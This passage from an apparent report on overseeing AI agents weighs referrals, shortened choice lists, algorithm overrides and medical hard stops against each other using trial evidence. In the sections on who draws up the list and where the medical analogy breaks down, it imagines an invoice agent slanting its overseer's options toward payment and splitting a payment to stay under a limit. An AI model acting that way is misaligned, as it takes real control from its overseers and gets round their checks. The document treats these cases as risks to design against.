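The referral saves €1,900. Suppose instead that only two of the 1,000 requests are harmful and that both reviewers make errors at the same rates as before. The company's losses fall to about €650 if the manager decides, but only to about €2,350 if the specialist does, because the company still pays €2,000 for the referrals. The manager might do worse, because rare harmful requests are easier to miss, but approving both would still cost the company only about €1,050.

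In general, referral pays when:

p × d × H > r + (1 − p) × f × W

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, and d is the fall in the share of harmful requests that get approved (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4). H is the cost of a harmful approval, and r is the cost of a referral. f is the rise in the share of sound requests that get refused (about 0.02), and W is the cost of a wrongful refusal. With the costs above, the two sides are equal when about 10.5 requests in 1,000 are harmful.

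That figure depends heavily on the costs. If each harmful approval lost the company €18,400, the amount of the supplier's invoice, referral would save money even if only one request in 3,500 were harmful. With 20 harmful requests, the manager becomes the cheaper reviewer once a wrongful refusal costs more than €100, as it easily could when a factory is waiting for parts.

The specialist must also be much better than the manager at catching harmful requests. With 20 harmful requests in 1,000, referral is worthwhile only if the specialist catches at least 21 percentage points more of them than the manager does. Suppose the company gives each of them 50 planted harmful requests, and the manager catches 40% while the specialist catches 80%. The 95% margin on the difference is about 18 points, so the true difference probably lies between 22 and 58 points. The low end is just above the required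 21, so the test is barely large enough to justify the referral.

The company could also bar approvals entirely, which loses €5 on every sound request, or refer only the risky requests to the specialist. Suppose software flags 200 of the 1,000 requests as risky, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. The specialist decides the flagged requests and the manager decides the rest.

| Rule | Loss with 20 harmful requests | Loss with 2 harmful requests |
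|---|---|---|
| The manager decides everything | €6,050 | €650 |
| The specialist decides everything | €4,150 | €2,350 |
| Nobody may approve | €4,900 | €4,990 |
| The specialist decides flagged requests only | €3,270 | €750 |

In the month with 20 harmful requests, even a complete ban costs less than leaving the manager free. This depends on a wrongful refusal costing only €5. At €10, the ban would cost €9,800 and leaving the manager free would cost €6,100. Referring only the flagged requests is the cheapest rule in the bad month and costs only €100 more than leaving the manager free in the good month, so it is attractive to a company that can't predict which kind of month it will have.

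### Experiments with shortened lists

A company can also leave the decision with the overseer but shorten the list of answers. For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a forest fire game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, while the other burning tiles may set fire to their neighbours. A burning tile goes out by itself after three steps, and the score is the number of tiles that never caught fire.

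The researchers trained an AI on the game and used it to decide which tiles the player could choose. At each step, the AI gives every burning tile a value, and the software rescales these so that the best tile has a value of 1 and the worst 0. The player may choose only among tiles whose value is within a set margin of the best. If four tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.91 and 0, a margin of 0.10 leaves the first three available. A margin of 0 forces the player to follow the AI, and a margin of 1 allows every tile. (The software also adds a small random boost to every value except the best one. This makes the results change smoothly with the margin, so the researchers need fewer games to find the best setting.)

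Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Their results were 29.65% better than those of unaided players, who chose freely, and 2.31% better than the AI's alone. Most of the first gain came from the AI, which was already far better than unaided players. The game's rewards count tiles lost to fire, so these percentages mean that for every 100 tiles unaided players lost, the AI lost about 72 and players with a shortened list lost about 70. People therefore improved only slightly on the AI's play, and the 2.31% is probably a little too high because it comes from the best of many margins tested.

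In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people should be able to choose answers outside the list they are given. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who were asked which of 16 things, such as a dog, a boat or a clock, appeared in a distorted photograph. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time. An image classifier, a program that gives each possible label a score, was right 84.8% of the time.

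The software builds each list from the classifier's scores. It first runs the classifier on 120 photographs whose correct labels are known and records the score that each correct label received. If the designer wants the correct label to appear on about 95% of lists, the software finds the highest score that 115 of the 120 correct labels reach or exceed. For each new photograph, it lists every label with at least that score. A clear picture of a dog might produce a list with one label, while a blurred one might produce "dog", "cat" and "bear".

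The designer has to balance how short the list is against how often it includes the correct label. When the correct label was on the list, people picked it more often from shorter lists, except when the photographs were so easy that length made no difference. But shorter lists leave out the correct label more often, and then the person can't be right. If 95% of lists include the correct label, people must pick it from 80% of those lists to match their unaided accuracy, and from about 89% to match the classifier.

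In the strict version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also answer "Other" and name any of the remaining labels. The strict version produced more accurate answers at every competitive setting. In the lenient version, people sometimes gave a correct answer that wasn't on the list, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was on the list. Those wrong answers include ones chosen from the list, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the "Other" option reduced accuracy.

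### Counterfactual harm

Restricting an overseer's choices can lead them to give a wrong answer when they would have given the right one alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and presents a method that limits how often it happens.

Suppose people would label 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly by themselves and 880 correctly with shortened lists. The lists omit the correct label for 50 photographs, 30 of which people would have labelled correctly without a list. The restriction therefore corrects 150 answers and spoils 30. Average accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but the rate of counterfactual harm is 3%.

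A designer can estimate this rate before imposing any restriction by asking people to decide a set of test cases freely, then counting the cases that a person got right but where the software's list would have omitted the right answer. If there are k such cases among n, the designer picks the shortest lists for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays below the chosen limit. With 200 test cases, the software may omit the right answer in at most nine cases that people got right if the limit is 5%, and in at most one if the limit is 1%.

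The estimate assumes that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter one. Nobody can check this for an individual, because the same person can't face the same case for the first time twice. Researchers can check the weaker assumption that people on average do at least as well with the shorter list, but it gives only a range. In the example, the 30 spoiled answers become a minimum. The maximum is 250, because there were 220 cases where people failed alone and the right answer was on the shorter list. They might have failed those with the list too, and each such failure could hide another spoiled answer elsewhere. In the researchers' own data, the range was often wide too.

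In the study, the software caused some counterfactual harm whenever it removed any choices, and the most accurate setting exceeded the 1% limit on this harm. A company therefore has to decide how many otherwise correct decisions it is willing to lose in exchange for higher average accuracy. The method also counts every mistake equally, so before using it for payments, a company would need to give more weight to an error on an €18,400 invoice than to one on a €40 invoice.

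Forced referral has the same effect. In the month with 20 harmful requests, the specialist refuses 30 sound requests. The manager would have refused only ten sound requests, and so would have approved at least 20 of those 30. If the two never make the same mistakes, referral replaces 34 correct decisions with wrong ones, by refusing 30 sound requests and approving four harmful ones. The company saves €1,900, but at least 20 suppliers have a reason to complain.

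### Overrides in hiring, bail and child welfare

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happens outside the laboratory when people may overrule a recommendation. It studies 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The data cover about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

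The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, they should have hired better people. Turnover was a serious cost for these firms, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent several weeks of that in paid training. For some of the firms, the researchers could also measure output per hour, and they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

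The firms did not assign discretion at random, so other differences between managers may explain part of the result. The data also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned down the job would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit both problems. Their conclusion is about averages, and some individual exceptions may still have been wise.

Judges in bail cases can differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, where an algorithm gave judges a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges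 did worse than it would have done, and most of these judges did no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, according to the working paper's summary.

A company with similar reviewers might want to restrict most of them and leave the best ones free, but it could mistake a lucky reviewer for a good one. Suppose ten reviewers all have a true catch rate of 60%, and each faces 20 planted requests. There is about a 41% chance that at least one of them catches 16 or more, for an observed rate of at least 80%. The company should retest any reviewer who scores well before giving them extra freedom.

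Closer supervision may not improve overrides either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing competitive elections followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the election. Afterwards the judges returned to their earlier habits, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. An overseer who knows that senior managers are watching may likewise follow the recommendation more often without judging any better.

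The strongest evidence for discretion comes from child-welfare screening. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who used a risk score when screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. A fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. If the agency had required them to follow the score, the software's errors would have determined decisions about families.

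The screeners also had the caller's account and the case records, so they could notice that a score didn't fit. This suggests that anyone who restricts an overseer should ask whether the overseer has information that the AI lacks. An accounts manager who sees only the AI agent's summary of an invoice has much less to contribute by overruling the agent than one who can telephone the supplier.

People may also accept a recommendation more readily if they can change it a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their results improved. This was true even when they could make only small adjustments, and allowing larger ones made little further difference. In the strict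 version of the photograph experiment, people had to answer from the shortened list, but employees can find ways around a rule they dislike, so a company needs their consent. The company might let the manager adjust a proposed payment by up to 5%, for instance to correct a rounding error, and require the manager to refer anything larger.

### How far the results apply to oversight

The most basic difference between an escalation and these experiments is the number of possible answers. When software removes seven of ten burning tiles, the player can still choose among three, but a manager who can only approve or refuse has no choice left if the software removes one option. Shortened lists therefore suit escalations with many possible answers, such as which of several accounts to pay or which repair to make first.

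The photographs also had known labels, and the fire game had a score. The company needs known answers to choose a threshold or estimate counterfactual harm, but for many escalations it never gets them. If the manager refuses an invoice as a forgery, the company may never learn whether it was genuine. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with bail, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and they had to develop new statistical methods to deal with it. A company can sometimes find out more directly by having someone investigate a random sample of refused invoices.

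The method for building lists also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. Many AI agents escalate when they are uncertain, so unusual cases are overrepresented among escalations. A forger also changes tactics once a company starts to detect the old ones. Lists that included the right answer 95% of the time last year might include it much less often today, even if the software hasn't changed.

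Both AIs in the experiments outperformed the people they helped, who were paid volunteers with no special expertise. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for tests with professionals such as doctors. The results give a company more reason to narrow choices where the AI agent has the better record, and less where the overseer is the expert. In medicine, software has been blocking experts' choices for longer, and some of those blocks did harm.

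### Who draws up the list

The AIs in these experiments also had no incentive to favor any particular answer, because the classifier's scores did not depend on what the person would choose. But an AI agent that escalates a payment has usually been told to complete a task, and it may have learned to treat an approval as progress. If it also writes the list of answers, it can influence which one its overseer chooses.

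Suppose the invoice agent offers the manager three options: pay now, pay half now and half next week, or pay with Friday's batch. All three send money to the new bank account. The list omits a call to the supplier's old telephone number, which would expose a forgery, so none of the options is right, however carefully the manager compares them. The agent may not have intended to deceive anyone, and may only have looked for ways to get the invoice paid.

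Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A manager who picks from an AI agent's list keeps the right to decide, and the audit log would record a human decision, but the agent has much of the control because it chose what the manager will consider.

An AI can also influence the overseer without removing any options. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when they began to receive recommendations along with an algorithm's predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same. A company that forbids its AI agents to remove options but lets them mark one as "recommended" still gives them considerable influence.

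Delegation theory offers a possible defence of restricting choices. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei (2022) consider a better-informed party that wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. If the other side lets that party choose from a range, it always picks its favourite, so its choice reveals nothing about the facts. Hu and Lei show that it can be better to let the informed party make a proposal that the other side may only accept or reject in favour of a fixed alternative. For an AI agent that always tries to get invoices paid, this would mean that the agent makes a single proposal, the manager accepts or refuses it, and the company, not the agent, decides in advance what happens after a refusal.

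When the manager needs more than two options, the company can write them in advance for each type of action. A change of bank details would then always include the option "call the supplier on the number we already hold", whether or not the AI agent suggested it. Similarly, in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025), the better-informed party can always choose from a default menu that the principal can't take away. For cases no one foresaw, a second AI system could write the options, provided it doesn't share the agent's task or rely only on the agent's summary.

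The company could also add "none of these" to the list. The photograph experiment suggests that this would lower accuracy when the list is honest, but it would let the manager reject a slanted list, meaning one that omits the right answer because of the AI agent's own aims. Suppose that with an honest list, the manager is right 90% of the time without the extra option and 87% of the time with it. With a slanted list, the manager is never right without the option and is right half the time with it. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the option is worth adding once more than about one list in 18 is slanted. If a mistake on a slanted list does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one list in 1,700.

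Those accuracy figures are invented, but a company can measure its own. It can take requests with known answers, remove the right option from some of the lists, and count how often the manager chooses "none of these" for the altered lists. A manager who does so for most of them is using the option well. If the manager always picks something from the list instead, the extra option would not help, and the company would have to make sure the right option stays on the list.

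## Choosing between a warning, a required reason and a block

Hospitals have tried warnings, required reasons and blocks on the orders that doctors place by computer. They use software called clinical decision support, which compares an order for a drug or test with the patient's record and a set of rules, and alerts the doctor if something looks wrong. The weakest type, a passive alert, displays a message that the doctor doesn't have to answer.

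Stronger alerts are not named consistently. In the studies that Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020) reviewed for *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, some "hard stops" only made the doctor click before moving on, while others prevented the doctor from ordering the test at all. An auditor who reads that a product has "hard stops" should therefore check whether users can get past them on their own.

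Doctors see so many alerts that they dismiss most of them, much as users of AI agents click through approval prompts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system in which 53,106 alerts a month interrupted hospital staff for a total of about 71 hours, or just under five seconds per alert. Designers turned to blocks partly because doctors were ignoring the warnings.

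### The Philadelphia trial

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a stronger alert for this pair of drugs in two Philadelphia hospitals. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, which relied on pharmacists to intervene.

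Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the new alert as a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

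Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the near-hard stop, and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the lower rate, they would have given it to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block changed roughly 85 orders.

The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that giving the control group only the usual practice would be unethical.

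The trial found about one delay for every 21 orders that the block changed. Whether the block was worth those delays depends on how much bleeding it prevented, which the main result doesn't measure because it only counts orders. The definition of success is also flawed, because it counts a doctor giving up on a drug that the patient needs as a "desired response". A company would make the same mistake if it blocked payments to new bank accounts and counted every abandoned payment as a prevented fraud.

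The hospitals later replaced the block with a telephone call. When a doctor orders both drugs, a pharmacist calls the doctor to discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### When a written reason helps

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a milder restriction on 1,963 clinicians, this time for the risky combination of warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group saw a passive alert, and the other had to respond to an alert before continuing. The trial's registry entry, *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, describes the response as a "reason for override".

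Requiring a response made no detectable difference. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of an inappropriate order runs from 31% lower to 116% higher, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. But it found no effect close to that of the near-hard stop. The two trials used different drugs, so the strength of the alert may not explain all of the difference between their results.

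Requiring written reasons did reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in a trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016). The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and randomly assigned each practice to use none, some or all of three measures. EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections* describes the measures: a warning against antibiotics that listed other treatments, a requirement to type a justification into the patient's electronic record, and emails comparing clinicians' prescribing with that of their peers.

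According to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to write a justification, and from 19.9% to 3.7% among those who received the comparisons. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the written justification accounts for only about seven of the 18 percentage points. A company that started requiring reasons without a control group could easily attribute the whole fall to them.

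Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) reports that the list of other treatments had no significant effect. Suggesting a safer action on an approval screen, such as showing the accounts manager "call the supplier" beside the approve button, may likewise change very little on its own.

Two differences may explain why requiring a reason helped with antibiotics but not with painkillers. The antibiotic justification went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. Also, antibiotics do nothing for many of the infections in the study, so doctors who prescribed them for those infections had no good reason to give, while a doctor who prescribes a painkiller with warfarin may have one. Neither trial tested these explanations, but they suggest asking for a reason where a bad decision would be embarrassing to defend,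 and making sure that somebody reads it.

If no person read the reasons, software like Sato's would accept any text, and overseers could easily start filling in the field without thinking. The company would also have to keep the requirement in place. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose again after the justifications and peer comparisons stopped.

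### Blocks and warnings compared directly

Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops in 2018. Four of these compared a hard stop with a soft stop, and the hard stop did better in three, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, the two worked equally well. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm. The review is therefore evidence that blocks change behaviour more than warnings do, but not that they are safer.

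The clearest comparison comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors often ordered laboratory tests that colleagues had already requested. In *Reducing duplicate testing*, Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) compared a warning that doctors could dismiss without explanation with a block that they could pass only by telephoning the laboratory and justifying the test. The block was effective 92.3% of the time and saved $16.08 per alert, while the warning was effective 42.6% of the time and saved $3.52 per alert.

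Physician's Weekly reports that in an earlier study at the clinic, a committee chose more than 1,200 tests that patients rarely need twice in a day. If a doctor tried to repeat one, the computer blocked the order and displayed the earlier result if available. The doctor could then telephone an office, which recorded the doctor's name, the test and the reason, and gave out a code that changed daily.

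Over two years the block prevented nearly 12,000 duplicate tests. Doctors asked to override it 414 times, and the office granted every request, so the benefit came from showing doctors the earlier result and making a repeat slightly tedious to order, rather than from refusing requests. Many doctors clicked several times before they read the message telling them to call, which suggests they would have dismissed an ordinary warning unread.

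A block that can be overridden by telephone suits a decision that can wait a few minutes. The call could be dangerous if a patient needed a drug at once, and useless if nobody answered at night. According to *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* in Today's Hospitalist, doctors had insisted on a way to override the block, and the whole medical staff had vetted the first dozen tests on the list.

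The clinic did not extend the block to its regional hospitals, choosing instead a warning that staff can bypass. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* explains that these hospitals have a different mix of staff, not all of whom enter orders by computer. CLN's *Focus on Laboratory Stewardship* says that hospitals can still expect duplicate orders to fall by at least 20–40% when they turn on bypassable warnings.

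A block can also be a rule that people enforce. In *Reduction in elective delivery at <39 weeks of gestation*, Clark and colleagues (2010) studied 27 American hospitals that tried to reduce early deliveries without a medical reason, because such deliveries put newborns at risk. According to NEJM Clinician, some hospitals prohibited these deliveries and had staff enforce the ban. Others relied on voluntary compliance, with colleagues reviewing the exceptions, and the rest only educated their doctors.

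Across all the hospitals, early elective deliveries fell from 9.6% of deliveries to 4.3%, and the hospitals with a ban improved most. Admissions of full-term babies to intensive care fell by 16%. Waiting can also harm a baby, which a count of early deliveries alone would not show, but the researchers saw no increase in stillbirths. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

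A broader review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, gives reason to be careful with such studies. It covers 69 studies of alerts of all strengths, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Improvements appeared in 89% of the non-randomised studies but only 62% of the randomised trials. Only five of the ten studies of drug interaction warnings, the kind that Strom and colleagues tested, found an improvement. Only about one study in six measured what happened to patients. Most of those found a benefit, but one found more infections after surgery.

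### Citigroup's mistaken trade

A trading error at Citigroup in London shows what can happen when a firm relies on warnings for a mistake that a block could catch. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning in detail. (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, is one of the two British regulators that fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.)

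A data feed had failed, so the field that the trader used to check the basket's value showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected. The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure because the market data was missing. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

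The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 messages were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. They removed $248 billion of orders. But they applied to individual shares, mostly those over a limit of $2 billion each, so the remaining $196 billion could continue. A final window then displayed the $196 billion total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK".

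Other controls stopped most of the remaining orders. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. It lost $48 million, and European share prices fell sharply for a few minutes.

The firm's New York desk had blocked baskets above a set total value since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. A limit like this removes very little useful discretion if the desk never has a good reason to sell more than $4 billion of shares in one basket. An accounts department could block any invoice 100 times larger than the supplier's previous largest, while leaving the manager free to judge an invoice twice the usual size.

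The blocks in place also contributed to the problem, because they removed the largest orders and let the rest through, leaving a smaller request that was still absurd. If one part of an AI agent's request breaks a hard limit by a wide margin, the software should normally hold the whole request, because the same error may have affected the other parts.

A restriction can also become too weak after somebody loosens it. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the error two years later. A temporary change to a limit should therefore have an end date.

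### Overrides that were justified

Before turning a warning into a block, a company should find out how often people are right to ignore the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of this question. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers who checked the overrides against patients' records and medical guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

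The differences between kinds of alert are more useful than those ranges, which are too wide to guide anyone. The table below uses results from one study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, as listed by Poly and colleagues. It shows the number of appropriate overrides per 100 alerts, calculated by multiplying the share of alerts that doctors overrode by the share of those overrides that reviewers found appropriate.

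| Subject of the alert | Appropriate overrides per 100 alerts | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 71 | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 23 | 5 |
| Patient's age | 31 | 48 |
| Patient's kidney function | 9 | 69 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 7 | 53 |

A block on allergy alerts would obstruct 71 sound decisions to prevent six bad ones. A block on kidney alerts would obstruct nine to prevent 69. If a is the share of overrides that are appropriate, H the cost of a bad override and W the cost of obstructing a good one, a block that nobody can pass is better than a warning when:

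H / W > a / (1 − a)

For the allergy alerts, a is 0.92, so a block is worthwhile only if a bad override does at least 11.5 times as much harm as obstructing a good one. For the kidney alerts, a is 0.12, and a block is worthwhile even if a bad override does only a seventh as much harm. The formula applies to a block that leaves doctors no other way to carry out the order. A block that lets them telephone for permission does less harm, because most of the sound orders still go ahead.

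A block can be appropriate for an alert in one setting when a warning is enough for the same alert in another. Reviewers judged only 12% of the drug-interaction overrides appropriate in the outpatient study, but 82% in a study of intensive care. Doctors in intensive care may have more reason to accept a risk, and they can watch the patient closely. A company with several offices should measure overrides in each office before applying the same rule everywhere.

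"Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings. An auditor should check whether the promised monitoring took place, since a sound override can become unsafe if nobody follows it up. If an accounts manager overrides a warning with "will confirm with supplier", the call records should include a call to that supplier.

### How blocks fail and which records show it

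A block's log records each attempt it stopped, but most of the block's failures can't be identified from the log alone. Each of the four delays in Philadelphia could have appeared in a log as an abandoned order, just as a successful block would. To detect delays, a company has to follow each blocked request until somebody completes it or confirms that it was wrong, and record any consequences in the meantime, such as a late fee or an idle factory.

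Some blocks encourage people to enter false information. In one study that Powers and colleagues reviewed, researchers suspected that staff entered incorrect values to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In another, doctors who had to complete a pain assessment often did so the fastest way they could, even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records. A company can look for values that cluster just below a limit, such as several €9,990 invoices under a €10,000 limit. It can also compare a sample of entries with evidence that the person who made them did not write.

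False reasons can also make a restriction look more successful than it is. Medical Xpress' *Oregon's hard-stop policy tied to drop in elective early delivery* (2016) describes a study of births before and after Oregon adopted a policy like the one at Clark's hospitals. The study counted early inductions and caesareans with no medical reason on the birth certificate. That count fell, but doctors could have lowered it either by waiting or by recording a reason more often. Nothing in the report suggests that Oregon's doctors wrote false reasons. An auditor would still want to compare the total number of early deliveries before and after the policy, since recording a reason doesn't change that total.

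People may also move their work somewhere the block doesn't apply. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a standard note. Documentation did not increase, and doctors said they avoided the standard note because of the block. The block's log would have shown fewer and fewer problems. Evidence of the workaround was in the notes doctors wrote instead, just as evidence of a payment workaround might be in the company's manual bank transfers.

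Software can also block a request because its own information is wrong. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for blood-thinning drugs, in which 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the patient's data was incomplete. Prescribers could ignore these alerts, but blocks triggered by the same errors would have held up correct prescriptions. Because the researchers were checking for errors, they also found two faults in the design of the alerts and fixed them quickly.

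People may think a block forbids more than it does. A 2017 North Carolina law limited a patient's first opioid prescription to five days for acute pain, or seven after surgery, but allowed a second prescription of any length. For *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021), Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues interviewed 38 prescribers and 14 hospital administrators. Two years after the law passed, many prescribers were still asking how refills fitted into it. If people never use a permitted exception, a company should check whether they know it exists.

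| Failure | Record that reveals it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from the first blocked attempt to the final outcome, with any losses | A faster way past the block, or a warning instead |
| False reasons | Entries compared with independent evidence; values just below a limit | A check of the fact itself |
| Workarounds | The same work done through other channels | A redesign with the people who do the work |
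| Blocked sound decisions | Expert review of a sample of overrides and abandoned requests | A narrower trigger |
| Wrong data | Blocked requests checked against the original documents | Suspension until someone corrects the data |
| Misunderstanding | Questions from staff; exceptions that nobody uses | A clearer message on the screen |

Involving users can prevent some of these failures. In the review by Powers and colleagues, three of the ten studies that measured users' reactions found that staff accepted the hard stops poorly. Project teams that reported better acceptance credited involving users, making repeated revisions and responding quickly to complaints. One team credited using blocks rarely. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023) also recommends including doctors and pharmacists in the decision to introduce a block.

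### When to withdraw a block

The Philadelphia researchers were running a trial, so an ethics board had the power to stop it. Most companies have no such board for changes to software settings. Before a block takes effect, the company should name somebody who can suspend it and write down the conditions for doing so. One serious loss caused by the block might be enough. For smaller losses, the company could suspend the block if it delays more than a set number of urgent payments by over an hour in a month.

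In the short term, the number of errors a block has caught is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. Suppose a block on payments to new accounts costs €200 in delays each time, and a forged invoice that gets through costs €18,400. If the manager would otherwise approve every forgery, the block pays for itself when more than about 1.1% of the payments it stops are forged. If the first 30 blocked payments are all genuine, the true share of forgeries could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The company would need about 275 genuine blocked payments in a row to conclude that the share is below 1.1%.

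Evidence that a block causes delays therefore tends to appear long before evidence that it prevents losses. People who are delayed can complain, but nobody can identify the patients whom the block saved from bleeding. As a result, a company may withdraw a good block too early. It can get evidence sooner by applying the rule to old requests with known outcomes, or by running the rule silently for a month and recording what it would have stopped. Either test would also reveal false triggers before they delayed anyone.

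The share of blocked people who request an exception and turn out to be right is a better measure of a block than the share of requests granted. The Cleveland office granted all 414 requests, but nearly 12,000 duplicate tests never went ahead. If almost everyone who was blocked had called and received permission, the block would have wasted their time and prevented almost no tests.

Withdrawing a block can also mean replacing it with something milder. The Philadelphia hospitals kept a pharmacist's call for the same two drugs, and the Cleveland Clinic's regional hospitals use a warning. If a payment block fails because it delays urgent invoices, the company could keep it for amounts above €50,000 and use a warning for the rest.

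### Where the medical analogy breaks down

In these hospitals, software checks a doctor's order, whereas in an escalation a human checks an action that an AI agent has proposed. The doctor has usually examined the patient and decided what to do before the software flags a problem, so a block overrides someone who may have information that the software lacks. The accounts manager did not propose the payment and may know only what the agent displayed on the screen. Blocking the manager's approval may therefore discard less knowledge than blocking a doctor's prescription, unless the manager has checked the facts independently.

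Requiring a written reason may also work less well when an AI agent escalates the decision. A doctor who must justify prescribing an antibiotic has to think of a reason, but an agent's request usually includes one. The manager can copy "matches the purchase order" into the box without checking anything. The required reason should therefore include a fact that the agent did not supply.

Unlike a laboratory test, an agent can also respond to a block. If it can't pay €18,400, it might prepare two payments of €9,200, each below the company's €10,000 limit for automatic payments. It might do this without intending to evade the rule, because splitting a payment can look like an ordinary way to finish the task. The limit should therefore apply to the total the agent sends to one account over a period, and the audit should track payments to the supplier's account as well as the manager's decisions.

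The clinical trials also tested only restrictions that made it harder for a doctor to go ahead with a treatment or test, so a block usually meant that the treatment or test didn't happen. Blocking a manager's approval is similar because the payment stays on hold. But blocking the manager's refusal would let the agent's payment go ahead over a human objection, and none of this evidence supports that.

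## Requiring a second person or referring the decision elsewhere

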